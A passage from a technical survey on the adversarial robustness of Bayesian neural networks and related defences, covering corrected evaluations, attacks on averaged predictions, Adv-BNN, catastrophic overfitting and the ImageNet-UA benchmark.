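2. The data do not determine how the network behaves off the manifold. For any network with an off-manifold gradient $v$, there is another with the same outputs on the manifold and the gradient $-v$.
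3. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under a uniform prior they have the same posterior probability.
4. Their gradients cancel when the defender averages over the posterior.

A fast-gradient or PGD attack that follows the average gradient would then have no direction to move in. The theorem requires unlimited data, a very large network, a uniform prior and the true posterior, not an approximation.

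Finding an opposite for each network does not prove that the average is zero, because the posterior must also weight the two sides equally. In a follow-up from the same group, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) call the earlier averaging result a conjecture and prove a version of it for the network's output. They assume an infinitely wide network with independent Gaussian priors and a data manifold that is a linear subspace.

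In that limit, the average output at $x$ is a weighted sum of terms that depend on $x$ only through its length and its dot products with the training images. Moving $x$ at right angles to the subspace leaves every dot product unchanged and affects the length only to second order, so the average output has zero gradient in that direction. This holds for any number of training images, but with few images the gradient along the subspace may still be large.

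### Why finite networks can remain vulnerable

Carbone and colleagues expected much of the protection to remain outside the limit. In a small regression problem with two inputs, Bortolussi and colleagues measured the average off-manifold gradient of Bayesian networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. At one noise setting, it fell from 0.056 with 16 hidden neurons to 0.013 with 512, compared with a fall from 0.43 to 0.12 for ordinary training. Averaging helps here, but the gradients don't cancel completely, and small gradients can add up over the hundreds or thousands of inputs in an image.

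A small gradient may also be enough for an attacker. The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's signs, so it can still work if the signs are informative, as Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge. They found that the variance of the gradient doesn't vanish, so individual networks in the posterior can remain vulnerable.

An attack could still succeed even if the gradient at the clean image were exactly zero. In both ordinary and Bayesian networks, a smooth, non-negative loss has a zero gradient wherever it equals zero, but it may rise steeply a short distance away. PGD's random starting point will also almost always lie off the manifold, where neither theorem applies.

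### Errors in the early tests

Carbone and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues examined the code and repeated the MNIST test with a budget of 0.3. The table compares the accuracy under attack of networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and with variational inference.

| Inference method | Attack | Reported | After corrections |
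|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Fast gradient sign | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | Fast gradient sign | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Feng and colleagues found two errors that weakened the attack. The networks produced such large scores that numerical overflow made the gradient exactly zero for many images, so a gradient attack could not change them. They solved this problem by dividing the scores by 100 while computing the perturbation, then tested the perturbation on the original network.

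The other error was applying softmax twice. Softmax is the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it automatically. A Bayesian network has to convert scores to probabilities before averaging, so the software applied softmax again to numbers that were already probabilities. With ten classes, this turns a probability of 1 for the correct class into 0.23. The loss can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46.

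They found the double softmax in every earlier study they examined, including a 2018 study in which Smith and Gal claimed that a network's uncertainty could reveal adversarial examples. That study's code also clipped noisy test images to the wrong range of pixel values, so the images all looked alike and the network appeared certain about them. In a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues, the attack followed the gradient of one randomly chosen network and took steps many thousands of times larger than the budget. Correcting these errors reduced accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 25.3% to 8.6% at a budget of 0.3.

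Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem. Bortolussi and colleagues also report that ZOO, an attack that needs only the network's outputs, was less effective against Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones. But ZOO estimates gradients from small changes in the outputs, so numerical overflow could distort its estimates too.

### Attacking the averaged prediction

The attack in the original experiments had another weakness, which was its target. It averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses. The classifier averages the networks' probabilities before answering, so Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction instead. For $K$ sampled networks that give the correct class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the two targets are

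$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(-\log p_k\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big).$$

Suppose there are two classes and three networks, and the attacker must choose between perturbations $u$ and $v$.

| Perturbation | Probabilities of the correct class | Average loss | Averaged probability | Loss of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 2.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
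| $v$ | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss picks $u$, which fools one network completely but leaves the classifier's answer correct. An attacker who maximises the loss of the averaged prediction picks $v$, which makes the classifier's answer wrong. The average loss is misleading because a single network's loss can grow without limit, while the probability it gives the correct answer can only fall to zero.

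The gradients differ in the same way. In the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, network $k$ has weight $p_k/\sum_j p_j$, so the attack concentrates on the networks that still answer correctly. The exact likelihood in the training defence weights attacks by the same formula. This weighting was a drawback for training, but it suits an attacker who has to lower the average of the $p_k$.

The attacker's best target depends on how the defender uses the networks. If the defender answers each query with one randomly drawn network, the attacker should try to fool as many networks as possible. In the example, $v$ is again the better choice, since it fools all three.

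Feng and colleagues also advise testers to leave random components such as dropout switched on, but to fix the normalisation layers, which otherwise adjust to the other images in the batch. Testers should then watch for vanishing gradients and raise the budget until the model fails. If it doesn't, the gradients may be misleading, and it may help to attack fixed samples from the posterior.

### How Bayesian networks perform under stronger attacks

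After correcting the earlier tests, Feng and colleagues trained their own networks with HMC and three approximate methods. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during training and prediction. Parameter-space variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, and function-space variational inference works with distributions over the network's outputs. The attack used 40 PGD steps, with ten posterior samples per step. The table shows accuracy for a four-layer convolutional network, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

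| Method | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, unaltered | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Parameter-space variational | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Function-space variational | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

All the Bayesian networks scored below the 10% expected from random guessing, and slightly below the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, ResNet-18 networks trained with the three approximate methods scored between 4.2% and 5.3%. The same networks had scored between 26% and 44% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, so a tester who used only that attack would have judged them fairly robust.

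The HMC result is the best test of the theory, because HMC comes closest to the true posterior. It suggests that a poor approximation of the posterior is not the only reason for the failures. But the network had only about 100,000 parameters, far from the infinite width in the theorem, and the sampler kept 100 draws after discarding another 100. A much larger network with a better-explored posterior might do better, but HMC's practical limit makes that hard to test.

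### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

A Bayesian network that misclassifies an attacked image could still be useful if its predictive uncertainty were high, because the defender could then refuse to classify the image. An attacked image is unlike the training data, so one might expect the sampled networks to disagree about it, which would raise the uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They had the detector reject the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images as the rejected share rose from 0% to 99%. If every attack succeeds and every clean image is classified correctly, a perfect detector scores 87.5% on this measure, a random one scores 50%, and one that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

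Ordinary PGD lowered the score on CIFAR-10 to between 20% and 23%, although it did not target uncertainty. It pushed images so far into the wrong class that the networks were more certain about them than about clean images. A two-stage attack, which first causes a wrong answer and then lowers the uncertainty, reduced the scores of all three approximate methods to about 20%. HMC scored higher. Its 60% on MNIST shows that its uncertainty gave some information about attacks there, but its 41% on Fashion-MNIST was worse than random rejection.

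Arce and colleagues describe two attacks that can target uncertainty directly in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. One moves a chosen average, such as the mean prediction, towards a value the attacker wants. The other reshapes the whole predictive distribution by minimising its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a target distribution. Both need only samples from the model's predictions and their gradients, so they also work when the posterior has no closed form.

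They applied the attacks to a small variational network trained on MNIST. Without an attack, its predictions were more uncertain for pictures of letters than for digits, so a defender could use this to filter out the letters. Perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5 nearly erased the difference. Raising the uncertainty for digits was easier than lowering it for letters.

Uncertainty about the weights can also limit what the attacker achieves. In linear regression with a known noise level, an attacker can raise only the part of the predictive uncertainty that comes from limited data. A large sample would have left little of this uncertainty to raise, so Arce and colleagues used just ten training points for this test. Even then, a perturbation of length 1 could not quadruple the predictive variance at a point close to the training data.

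### Adv-BNN: a weight distribution trained against attacks

Liu, Li and colleagues agreed that a Bayesian network has no defence of its own, and added adversarial training. Their network has an approximate posterior $q_\psi(\theta)$ made up of an independent Gaussian for each weight, so $\psi$ contains the means and widths. Training solves

$$\min_\psi\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_\psi}\big[L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

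For each batch, the algorithm runs PGD, drawing new weights at every step, then holds the altered images fixed while it updates the means and widths. Liu, Li and colleagues reduce the Kullback–Leibler penalty for small data sets or large networks, where it would otherwise be too strong. Storing a width for every weight doubles the number of parameters, but training takes only slightly longer.

The maximum is outside the average over weights, so the attacker must choose one perturbation for all the networks. Random weights, like BAL's samples, can therefore help if the networks have different weaknesses, but the attack is still a single worst case.

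On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget of 0.035 (about 9/255), Adv-BNN scored 45.4% under PGD, while the same type of network with ordinary adversarial training scored 31.1%, which is the claimed gain of 14 percentage points. Their accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, at 79.7% and 80.3% respectively. However, the baseline was low. Two years later, Dong and colleagues' PGD-trained network reached 49.4%, with a larger architecture and a slightly smaller perturbation budget.

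In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) argued that the attack was too weak because each PGD step used the gradient from a single draw of the weights. He averaged the gradients over many draws and repeated the test on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. He also tuned the ordinary adversarially trained network.

| STL-10 model | Unaltered images | Budget 0.035 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
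| Adv-BNN, single-draw attack | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged attack | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, tuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN trained with averaged attacks, averaged attack | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Against the averaged attack, the original Adv-BNN lost its advantage at the smaller budget and did worse than the tuned network at the larger one. It was still more accurate on unaltered images. Training with averaged attacks gave the best result at both budgets. The 2.6-point lead at 0.07 is too large to be explained by the choice of 8,000 test images, but Zimmermann cautioned that differences in tuning might explain these small gains.

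Liu, Li and colleagues had checked their attack by increasing the number of PGD steps to 1,000, which hardly changed the accuracy. A simple calculation shows why this check could miss the problem. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value varies between draws with a standard deviation five times its mean. A single draw has the right sign only 58% of the time. If each step is a fifth of the budget, the pixel value's long-run average shift in the harmful direction is only about 53% of the budget, however many steps the attack takes. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws at each step gives the right sign 90% of the time and raises the average shift to about 97% of the budget.

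Zimmermann's results cast doubt on the 14-point gain, but he did not repeat the CIFAR-10 test because of problems with the published code. His results may also overstate Adv-BNN's robustness, because his attack averages the gradients of separate losses, as Carbone and colleagues' attack did. An attack on the averaged prediction could reduce the accuracy further.

### Preventing collapse in the weight distribution

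Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) argued in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* that adversarial training can also lead to mode collapse in such a network, meaning that the approximate posterior covers only one of several groups of weights that fit the data well. The sampled networks would then resemble one another and share the same weaknesses. An entropy term like ADT's would not directly prevent this, because it spreads out the attacks, not the weights.

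Their method keeps the sampled networks from collapsing onto one mode. It also adds an "information gain" term to the objective, which pushes the network to learn similar information from the clean and attacked versions of an image. They prove that minimising this term allows the risk under attack to approach the ordinary risk on the training data. This helps only if the ordinary risk is low, since the two risks can also be close when both are high.

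Doan and colleagues report improvements of up to 20% over adversarial training and Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, under PGD with a budget of 0.035. For a network with random weights, the size of such a gain depends heavily on the attack. Averaging the gradients in the attack had lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy by 7.3 points on STL-10 at this budget, and the drop could differ between the two methods. Feng and colleagues discuss the new method but did not include it in their re-tests, so their results do not test the gain.

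They object that the trained distribution no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. Variational inference approximates a posterior for a fixed data set, but both Adv-BNN and its successor replace the images with attacks that change as the weights change. The spread of the weights therefore need not reflect how much uncertainty the data leave about them. This does not make the networks less robust, but a defender who wants to use their uncertainty, for instance to decide which images to send to a human reviewer, would have to test separately whether it is reliable.

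## Tests against attacks left out of training

When researchers say that a defence works against "unseen" attacks, they can mean at least five things:

- **A new algorithm.** The attacker searches the same set of perturbations by a different method.
- **A larger budget.** The attacker keeps the norm but moves the input further.
- **Another norm.** The attacker measures the perturbation differently, so the new set only partly overlaps the old one.
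- **A change that no norm describes well**, such as a small rotation.
- **An adaptive attacker**, who designs the attack with knowledge of the defence.

Adaptation concerns what the attacker knows, not how far the input moves, so an adaptive attack can also stay within the training budget.

Success against one kind of unseen attack is weak evidence of success against others, because a perturbation within the size limit under one norm can exceed the limit under another.

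The claims for the Bayesian methods differ in the same way, and some tests were narrower than the claims.

| Method | Claimed protection | Unseen attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| BAL | Attackers who exceed the assumed limits | A range of budgets |
| ADT | New algorithms under the same threat model | New algorithms |
| ACRA | Spammers with uncertain aims and knowledge | None, since the filter modelled the only disguise used |
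| Bayesian networks without training on attacks | Attacks that follow gradients | Adaptive attacks by Feng and colleagues, which nearly always succeeded |
| Adv-BNN | Better accuracy under PGD than ordinary adversarial training | An adaptive attack by Zimmermann, which removed the advantage on STL-10 |
| Training defence of Arce and colleagues | "Entirely different attack modalities" | A stronger algorithm and a larger budget |

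Dong and colleagues limited their claim for ADT to what they tested. The claim in the last row is the broadest, and is based on experiments with images and with numerical predictions.

### The MNIST experiment

Arce and colleagues used a small Bayesian network with two convolutional layers and an independent Gaussian for each weight. They attacked it within an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, using either one gradient step or 50 steps of PGD. The figures here come from the paper's first version, dated October 2025.

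The adversarial-training baseline trained on equal numbers of clean images and images altered by a one-step attack. OS50 used the same mix but added Gaussian noise to the altered images. MIX used the mixture channel, and NN50 used a learned attacker for half of each batch. The two purification defences kept a normally trained network and inferred the clean input at prediction time.

The table also gives the log loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct digit. Lower is better, and a model that gave all ten digits equal probability would score 2.30.

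| Defence | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, PGD | Log loss, unaltered | Log loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| OS50 | 96% | 81% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| MIX | 97% | 86% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| NN50 | 96% | 81% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Online purification | 89% | 83% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |
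| Offline purification | 87% | 80% | 77% | 10.18 | 10.71 |

OS50, MIX and NN50 matched the undefended network's accuracy on unaltered images and were far more accurate than it under PGD. Training only on attacked images reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 84% with the noisy one-step attack and 59% with the learned attacker.

Under PGD, MIX classified 70% of the images correctly, but its log loss was 2.88, worse than assigning equal probability to every digit. It must therefore have given some wrong digits very high probabilities. A defender could not rely on its probabilities under this attack, for instance to decide when to ask a person.

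Two other attacks targeted the model's uncertainty. One maximised the entropy of the prediction, and the other, PGD+, used 25 steps to raise the loss and 25 to raise the entropy. Both lowered accuracy less than PGD did, leaving the undefended network at 89% and 53% respectively. Raising the entropy makes the predicted probabilities more equal, which can undo a confident wrong answer.

Arce and colleagues also tested whether a defender could use uncertainty to filter inputs. They mixed equal numbers of digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, then attacked the digits to cause errors and raise uncertainty, and the clothing to lower it. After the most uncertain half of the images was discarded, MIX and NN50 were more accurate on the rest than the purification defences at every attack strength.

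### Where the gain came from

Adding noise to the one-step attack produced the largest improvement in the table, raising accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%. Replacing that noisy attack (OS50) with a mixture (MIX) added only 3 points, which is less than OS50's standard deviation of 6. MIX did slightly better than OS50 under every attack, so variety may help a little. But NN50, which Arce and colleagues cite as further support for diverse training attacks, was 7 points worse than OS50 under PGD.

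The standard deviations may also understate the uncertainty, because they describe variation across three test sets and may not include variation between training runs. In the separate comparison of training objectives, the same mixture had standard deviations of up to 27 points under a PGD attack with the same budget.

### What the mixture contained

Descriptions of the mixture used to train MIX differ, so it is unclear whether PGD was an unseen attack for it. In the main text, Arce and colleagues write that the mixture combined several attack types, including PGD and PGD+, with varying parameters. If so, training included two of the test attacks.

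In the appendix, the mixture consists of noise alone and three one-step attacks of length 1, with noise added after the gradient step. The training times fit this version better. A batch took nearly twice as long with MIX as with standard training, which is about what one extra gradient calculation would add. An attack with dozens of steps would have taken much longer. The timing is not conclusive, though, because Arce and colleagues had optimised the standard training code less thoroughly than the MIX code.

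According to the appendix, the PGD attack used in testing took 50 steps, rather than the one step used in training, and could move the image twice as far, but its norm was not new. The entropy attack was not entirely new either, because one component of MIX had already maximised entropy in training.

Even the larger budget was only partly new, because the noise added in training could make the total change to an image longer than 1. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.062 for each of the 784 pixel values, the perturbation and noise together would typically have a length of 2, the test budget. But almost all the extra length would be in random directions, so a harmful perturbation of length 2 would still be new to the model.

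### Numerical predictions

Arce and colleagues repeated the comparison on three regression problems: wine quality, the energy efficiency of buildings and California house prices. The table gives the root-mean-square error on unaltered inputs and under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.

| Defence | Wine | Wine, PGD | Energy | Energy, PGD | California | California, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
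| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| MIX | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| NN50 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Online purification | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

On the wine data, the attack multiplied the undefended model's error by 20, and both MIX and NN50 prevented nearly all of the increase. The log loss was 149 without a defence, 1.77 with MIX and 1.34 with NN50. On the energy data, MIX had the lowest error under PGD, but under PGD+ its error was 4.69, compared with 3.17 for online purification.

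The California results are much weaker. MIX had a larger error than the undefended model under PGD, the one-step attack and the entropy attack. Its error was lower only under PGD+, at 0.63 compared with 0.76. Under the other three attacks, its log loss was slightly lower than the undefended model's, so its predicted uncertainty matched its errors better even though its predictions were worse. Under PGD+, its log loss was less than half the undefended model's, at 2.36 compared with 4.96.

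On the California data, NN50 reduced the error under PGD only from 0.43 to 0.41 and raised the error on unaltered inputs from 0.20 to 0.33, so a defender who expected few attacks would have done better with the undefended model. That model was much less vulnerable here than on the wine data, so a defence had less error to remove.

### A baseline that hardly worked

OS50 outperformed adversarial training, and Arce and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from a random attack than from a deterministic one. But several results suggest that the adversarial training baseline performed worse than the method can, which would make the comparison unfair.

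On MNIST, the baseline was 9 points less accurate than OS50 on unaltered images, although both were trained on the same share of clean images. Under the entropy attack, the baseline scored 79%, compared with 89% for the undefended network. On the California data, the baseline's error under PGD was about four times that of a model with no defence, although training against attacks should not normally make a model so much more vulnerable.

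The baseline also differs from the method of Mądry and colleagues, who trained against many-step attacks. One-step training takes less computation, but it can fail in a characteristic way.

### Catastrophic overfitting

During training against a one-step attack, a network may suddenly lose its resistance to many-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does worse on new data than on its training data, because accuracy under PGD, a many-step attack, drops to zero even on the training images.

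The failure can happen because a one-step attack tests the loss at only one altered image. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.1 at the clean image, 5 halfway to the limit, and 0.1 at the limit. A one-step attack that moves the full distance to the limit finds a loss of 0.1, so training on that image does little to change the network. PGD with steps of a quarter of that distance reaches the peak after two steps.

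Wong and colleagues found that a random starting point could prevent the failure. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a network trained with one-step attacks that started from the clean image had 0% accuracy under PGD. Starting the attacks from a random perturbation within the budget raised this accuracy to 44.0%. Stopping training before the collapse also helped, but the resulting network had only 71.1% accuracy on unaltered images.

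The random start does not always suffice. It worked less reliably for larger budgets, so de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, made the noise stronger. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Add uniform noise to each pixel value, usually up to twice the attack's budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image and take one full step that raises the loss.
3. Train on the result without cutting the total change back to the budget.

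Clipping the perturbation would remove part of the gradient step, so stronger noise would weaken the attack. Without clipping, both the noise and the gradient step can be large. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a PreActResNet-18 network, with the same perturbation budget in training and testing.

| Training method | Unaltered, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the clean image | 86.4% | 0% | 0% |
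| One step from a random start | 84.1% | 46.1% | 0% |
| N-FGSM | 80.6% | 48.1% | 27.7% |
| Ten-step PGD | 80.7% | 51.3% | 32.2% |

Making the one-step attack larger without adding noise did not prevent the collapse. With noise, the collapse did not occur and the loss stayed smooth around the images. Noise probably helps because the attack starts from a different point each time, so a misleading gradient at the clean image no longer keeps the training loss low. Gaussian noise worked about as well as uniform noise of the same standard deviation.

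N-FGSM turns each clean image into a randomly altered one, so it defines an attack distribution. But de Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation and don't claim that it represents what attackers might do. They show that randomness can greatly improve one-step training without any model of the attacker.

### Whether noise explains the gain

Catastrophic overfitting is not an established explanation for the jump from 14% to 67% on MNIST, although that jump resembles the one from 0% to 48.1% on CIFAR-10. A network with catastrophic overfitting should resist the one-step attack used in training, but the MNIST baseline scored only 44% under a one-step attack, 12 points more than the undefended network.

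However, that test may not have used the training attack. The one-step attacks in MIX had length 1, while the test attack had length 2. If the baseline also trained at length 1, it could have learned to resist that attack and still failed at length 2. Measuring the baseline's accuracy under one-step and PGD attacks of the training length would distinguish catastrophic overfitting from a more general training problem.

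The norm doesn't settle the question either, because de Jorge and colleagues also observed the failure with $\ell_2$ attacks, though usually at larger budgets than researchers normally test. An $\ell_2$ length of 1 on MNIST would change every pixel value by about 9/255 if spread evenly, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 would change each value by only 2.3/255. By this measure the MNIST attacks were not small, but the two data sets differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

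One-step training can work on MNIST. Wong and colleagues trained a small network with 16 and 32 convolutional filters, the same numbers as Arce and colleagues. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, one-step training from a random start reached 88.8% accuracy under PGD, while 40-step training reached 89.9%. Both networks scored 99.2% on unaltered images. These results show that a much better one-step baseline was available with almost no extra computation. Because the threat models differ, they don't establish what either method would score with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.

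The parallel between OS50 and N-FGSM is limited because they add noise at different stages. OS50 computes the gradient at the clean image and adds noise after the step, so training never uses gradients from nearby points. With a noise level of 0.05 per pixel, the final image would vary by only about 0.05 along the direction of a step of length 1, so it would hardly ever reach a peak halfway along the step.

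Randomness after the step can still help if it changes how far the attack goes. In another experiment, de Jorge and colleagues took the attack with a random start and multiplied each pixel's change by a random number between 0 and 1. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 39.4% at a budget of 8/255. N-FGSM did better, reaching 49.5%. Gaussian noise after the step may work for a different reason, such as making the loss smoother in directions the attack does not follow.

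Noise alone probably does not account for the whole gain. De Jorge and colleagues found that it improved robustness against small perturbations but gave little protection against larger ones, in line with the early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. Most plausibly, the noise made an attack that needs little compute usable for training. That would be useful, but it would not show that representing uncertainty about the attacker works better than searching harder for the worst attack.

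### Whether the attacks suited the purification defences

Online purification had the highest accuracy under PGD, at 81%, but this result depends on how the attack computed its gradients. A normal white-box attack alters an image to raise the classifier's loss on it. The purification defences, however, run the classifier only on training images and use the altered image to weight them.

An attack on the underlying classifier could therefore fail even if the defence is not robust. Arce and colleagues describe their MNIST attacks as white-box but do not describe an attack designed for the weights. Some regression results suggest that the attacks had little effect. On the wine data, online purification had an error of 1.11 on unaltered inputs and 1.07 under the one-step attack. An effective attack should raise the error, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

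An attacker who knows the defence can target the weights directly. For one setting of the classifier's parameters, let $m_i$ be the attacked version of training image $i$, $w_i$ its weight, and $p_i$ the probability that the classifier gives the correct label on that training image. The defence predicts the correct label with probability $P=\sum_i w_i p_i$. If the channel adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient is

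$$\nabla_{x'}P=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i w_i\,(p_i-P)\,m_i.$$

Moving the image against this gradient takes it away from training images that support the correct label and towards those that support another. Calculating the gradient is no harder than making the prediction.

A small change to $x'$ may be enough for an attack to succeed. Suppose the closest $m_i$ is 8 away and shows the correct digit, the closest one showing a different digit is 8.5 away, and the two are 10 apart. Moving $x'$ by 0.41 in the direction from the first to the second makes them equally close. The test budget of 2 is almost five times as large. With many training images, the attacker would have to overcome more than one of them, but the example shows why the 81% under an ordinary attack could greatly overstate robustness.

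Even an attack that follows this gradient could appear to fail, because the gradient vanishes when one training image has nearly all the weight. That image's $p_i$ almost equals $P$, and every other term is close to zero. A tester would then need to work with the logarithms of the weights or move the input directly towards training images of other classes.

The log loss suggests that this concentration of weight occurred. Offline purification classified 87% of unaltered images correctly but had a log loss of 10.18. The loss on a correctly classified image is at most 2.30, because the most probable of ten digits has a probability of at least 0.1. The loss on the misclassified images must therefore average at least 60, which corresponds to a probability below $10^{-26}$ for the correct digit. Arce and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of both purification defences to oversmoothing, but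 oversmoothing would make predictions less confident. Near-certainty in wrong answers is consistent with a single training image determining the prediction.

Online purification was almost unaffected by attacks on the California data, but its error on unaltered inputs was more than twice that of the undefended model. This also weakens the regression results as evidence of robustness. Stability has to be weighed against accuracy, because a model that ignored its inputs would be completely unaffected by attacks.

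Wong and colleagues list several earlier defences that stronger attacks later defeated, which is a reason to insist on adaptive tests. Arce and colleagues derive one of these, adversarial logit pairing, as a special case of their training defence, so deriving a defence from a Bayesian model does not ensure that it will survive such attacks. MIX and NN50 are easier to test than purification because they classify the altered image directly. An attack on them needs the gradient of the averaged prediction, estimated with enough weight samples at each step.

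### A comparison that could decide

A better test of the training defence would vary the strength of the attack and the noise separately. The same network would learn from one of four attacks:

| | No noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | The existing baseline | OS50 |
| PGD with many steps | Standard adversarial training | A noisy PGD channel |

All four versions should use the same attack length and the same share of clean images. Arce and colleagues already define a noisy PGD channel, so the experiment would need no new method. If PGD without noise matched OS50 and MIX, their lead over the baseline would come from the baseline's weak attack. If noise still improved training with PGD, particularly against larger budgets or another norm, the randomness of the attack would itself be helping.

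Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this advantage would be small. ADT beat a carefully tuned PGD baseline by 0.8 points, and Dong, Qu and colleagues gained about 1.6 points by training on ten PGD attacks per image instead of one. Those tests used many-step attacks in both arms, unlike the comparison that produced a 53-point gain on MNIST. MNIST may behave differently, so the four-way experiment would still be worthwhile.

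Testing uncertainty about the budget would need another pair of models. One could train on attacks of different lengths, for instance length 1 with probability 0.8 and length 3 with probability 0.2. The other could always train on the one length that gives the best result on a separate set of validation attacks. Testing both at lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 would show whether mixing lengths better balances defence against likely attackers with defence against stronger ones, and whether any benefit extends beyond the largest attack in training. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show whether the differences exceed the variation between runs.

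## Whether robustness carries over to other kinds of attack

The case for training on varied attacks assumes that a model trained on many kinds of attack will also resist new kinds. The experiments on Bayesian methods hardly tested this, because their unseen attacks were mostly new algorithms or larger budgets. Tests of ordinary adversarial training on warped images, changed colours and simulated snow provide better evidence.

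### A benchmark of unfamiliar distortions

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a set of attacks that defenders may not use in training. The 2023 version has 19 attacks, eight of which form the core test. Different attacks overlay wood-grain rings on the image, add snowflakes, stretch and bend it, pixelate it, cover it with coloured polygons or alter its JPEG-compressed form.

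Each attack is a function $A$ that turns an image $x$ and a list of settings $\delta$ into an altered image $x'=A(x,\delta)$. In the snow attack, for example, $\delta$ controls the intensity of individual flakes. PGD searches for the most harmful settings with $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. This limit applies to the settings, not the pixels, so the image can change by far more than the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit allows.

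Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as expected accuracy over a distribution $\mathcal{A}$ of adversaries:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_x^A}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big],$$

where $S_x^A$ is the set of images that adversary $A$ can make from $x$. The formula averages over attackers but assumes that each one finds its worst attack. In the benchmark, each core attack has probability 1/8, so the score is simply the mean accuracy over the eight. These equal weights are a convention for scoring and don't represent beliefs about real attackers.

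| Model | Unaltered images | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 4/255 | Mean over eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Some robustness carries over. Training on $\ell_2$ attacks raised ResNet-50's mean accuracy by 12 points across eight attacks that did not appear in training. But the gain was very uneven. The same network scored 39.7% under the JPEG attack and 0.3% under the coloured polygons.

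DINOv2, which learned its image features through large-scale pretraining and not adversarial training, had the highest mean of the models tested. ConvNeXt-V2-large also beat both adversarially trained ResNets, even though it failed completely under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. These models are larger and newer than ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. But it shows that a score under one norm is a poor predictor of performance under other kinds of attack.

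### Adding more attacks to training

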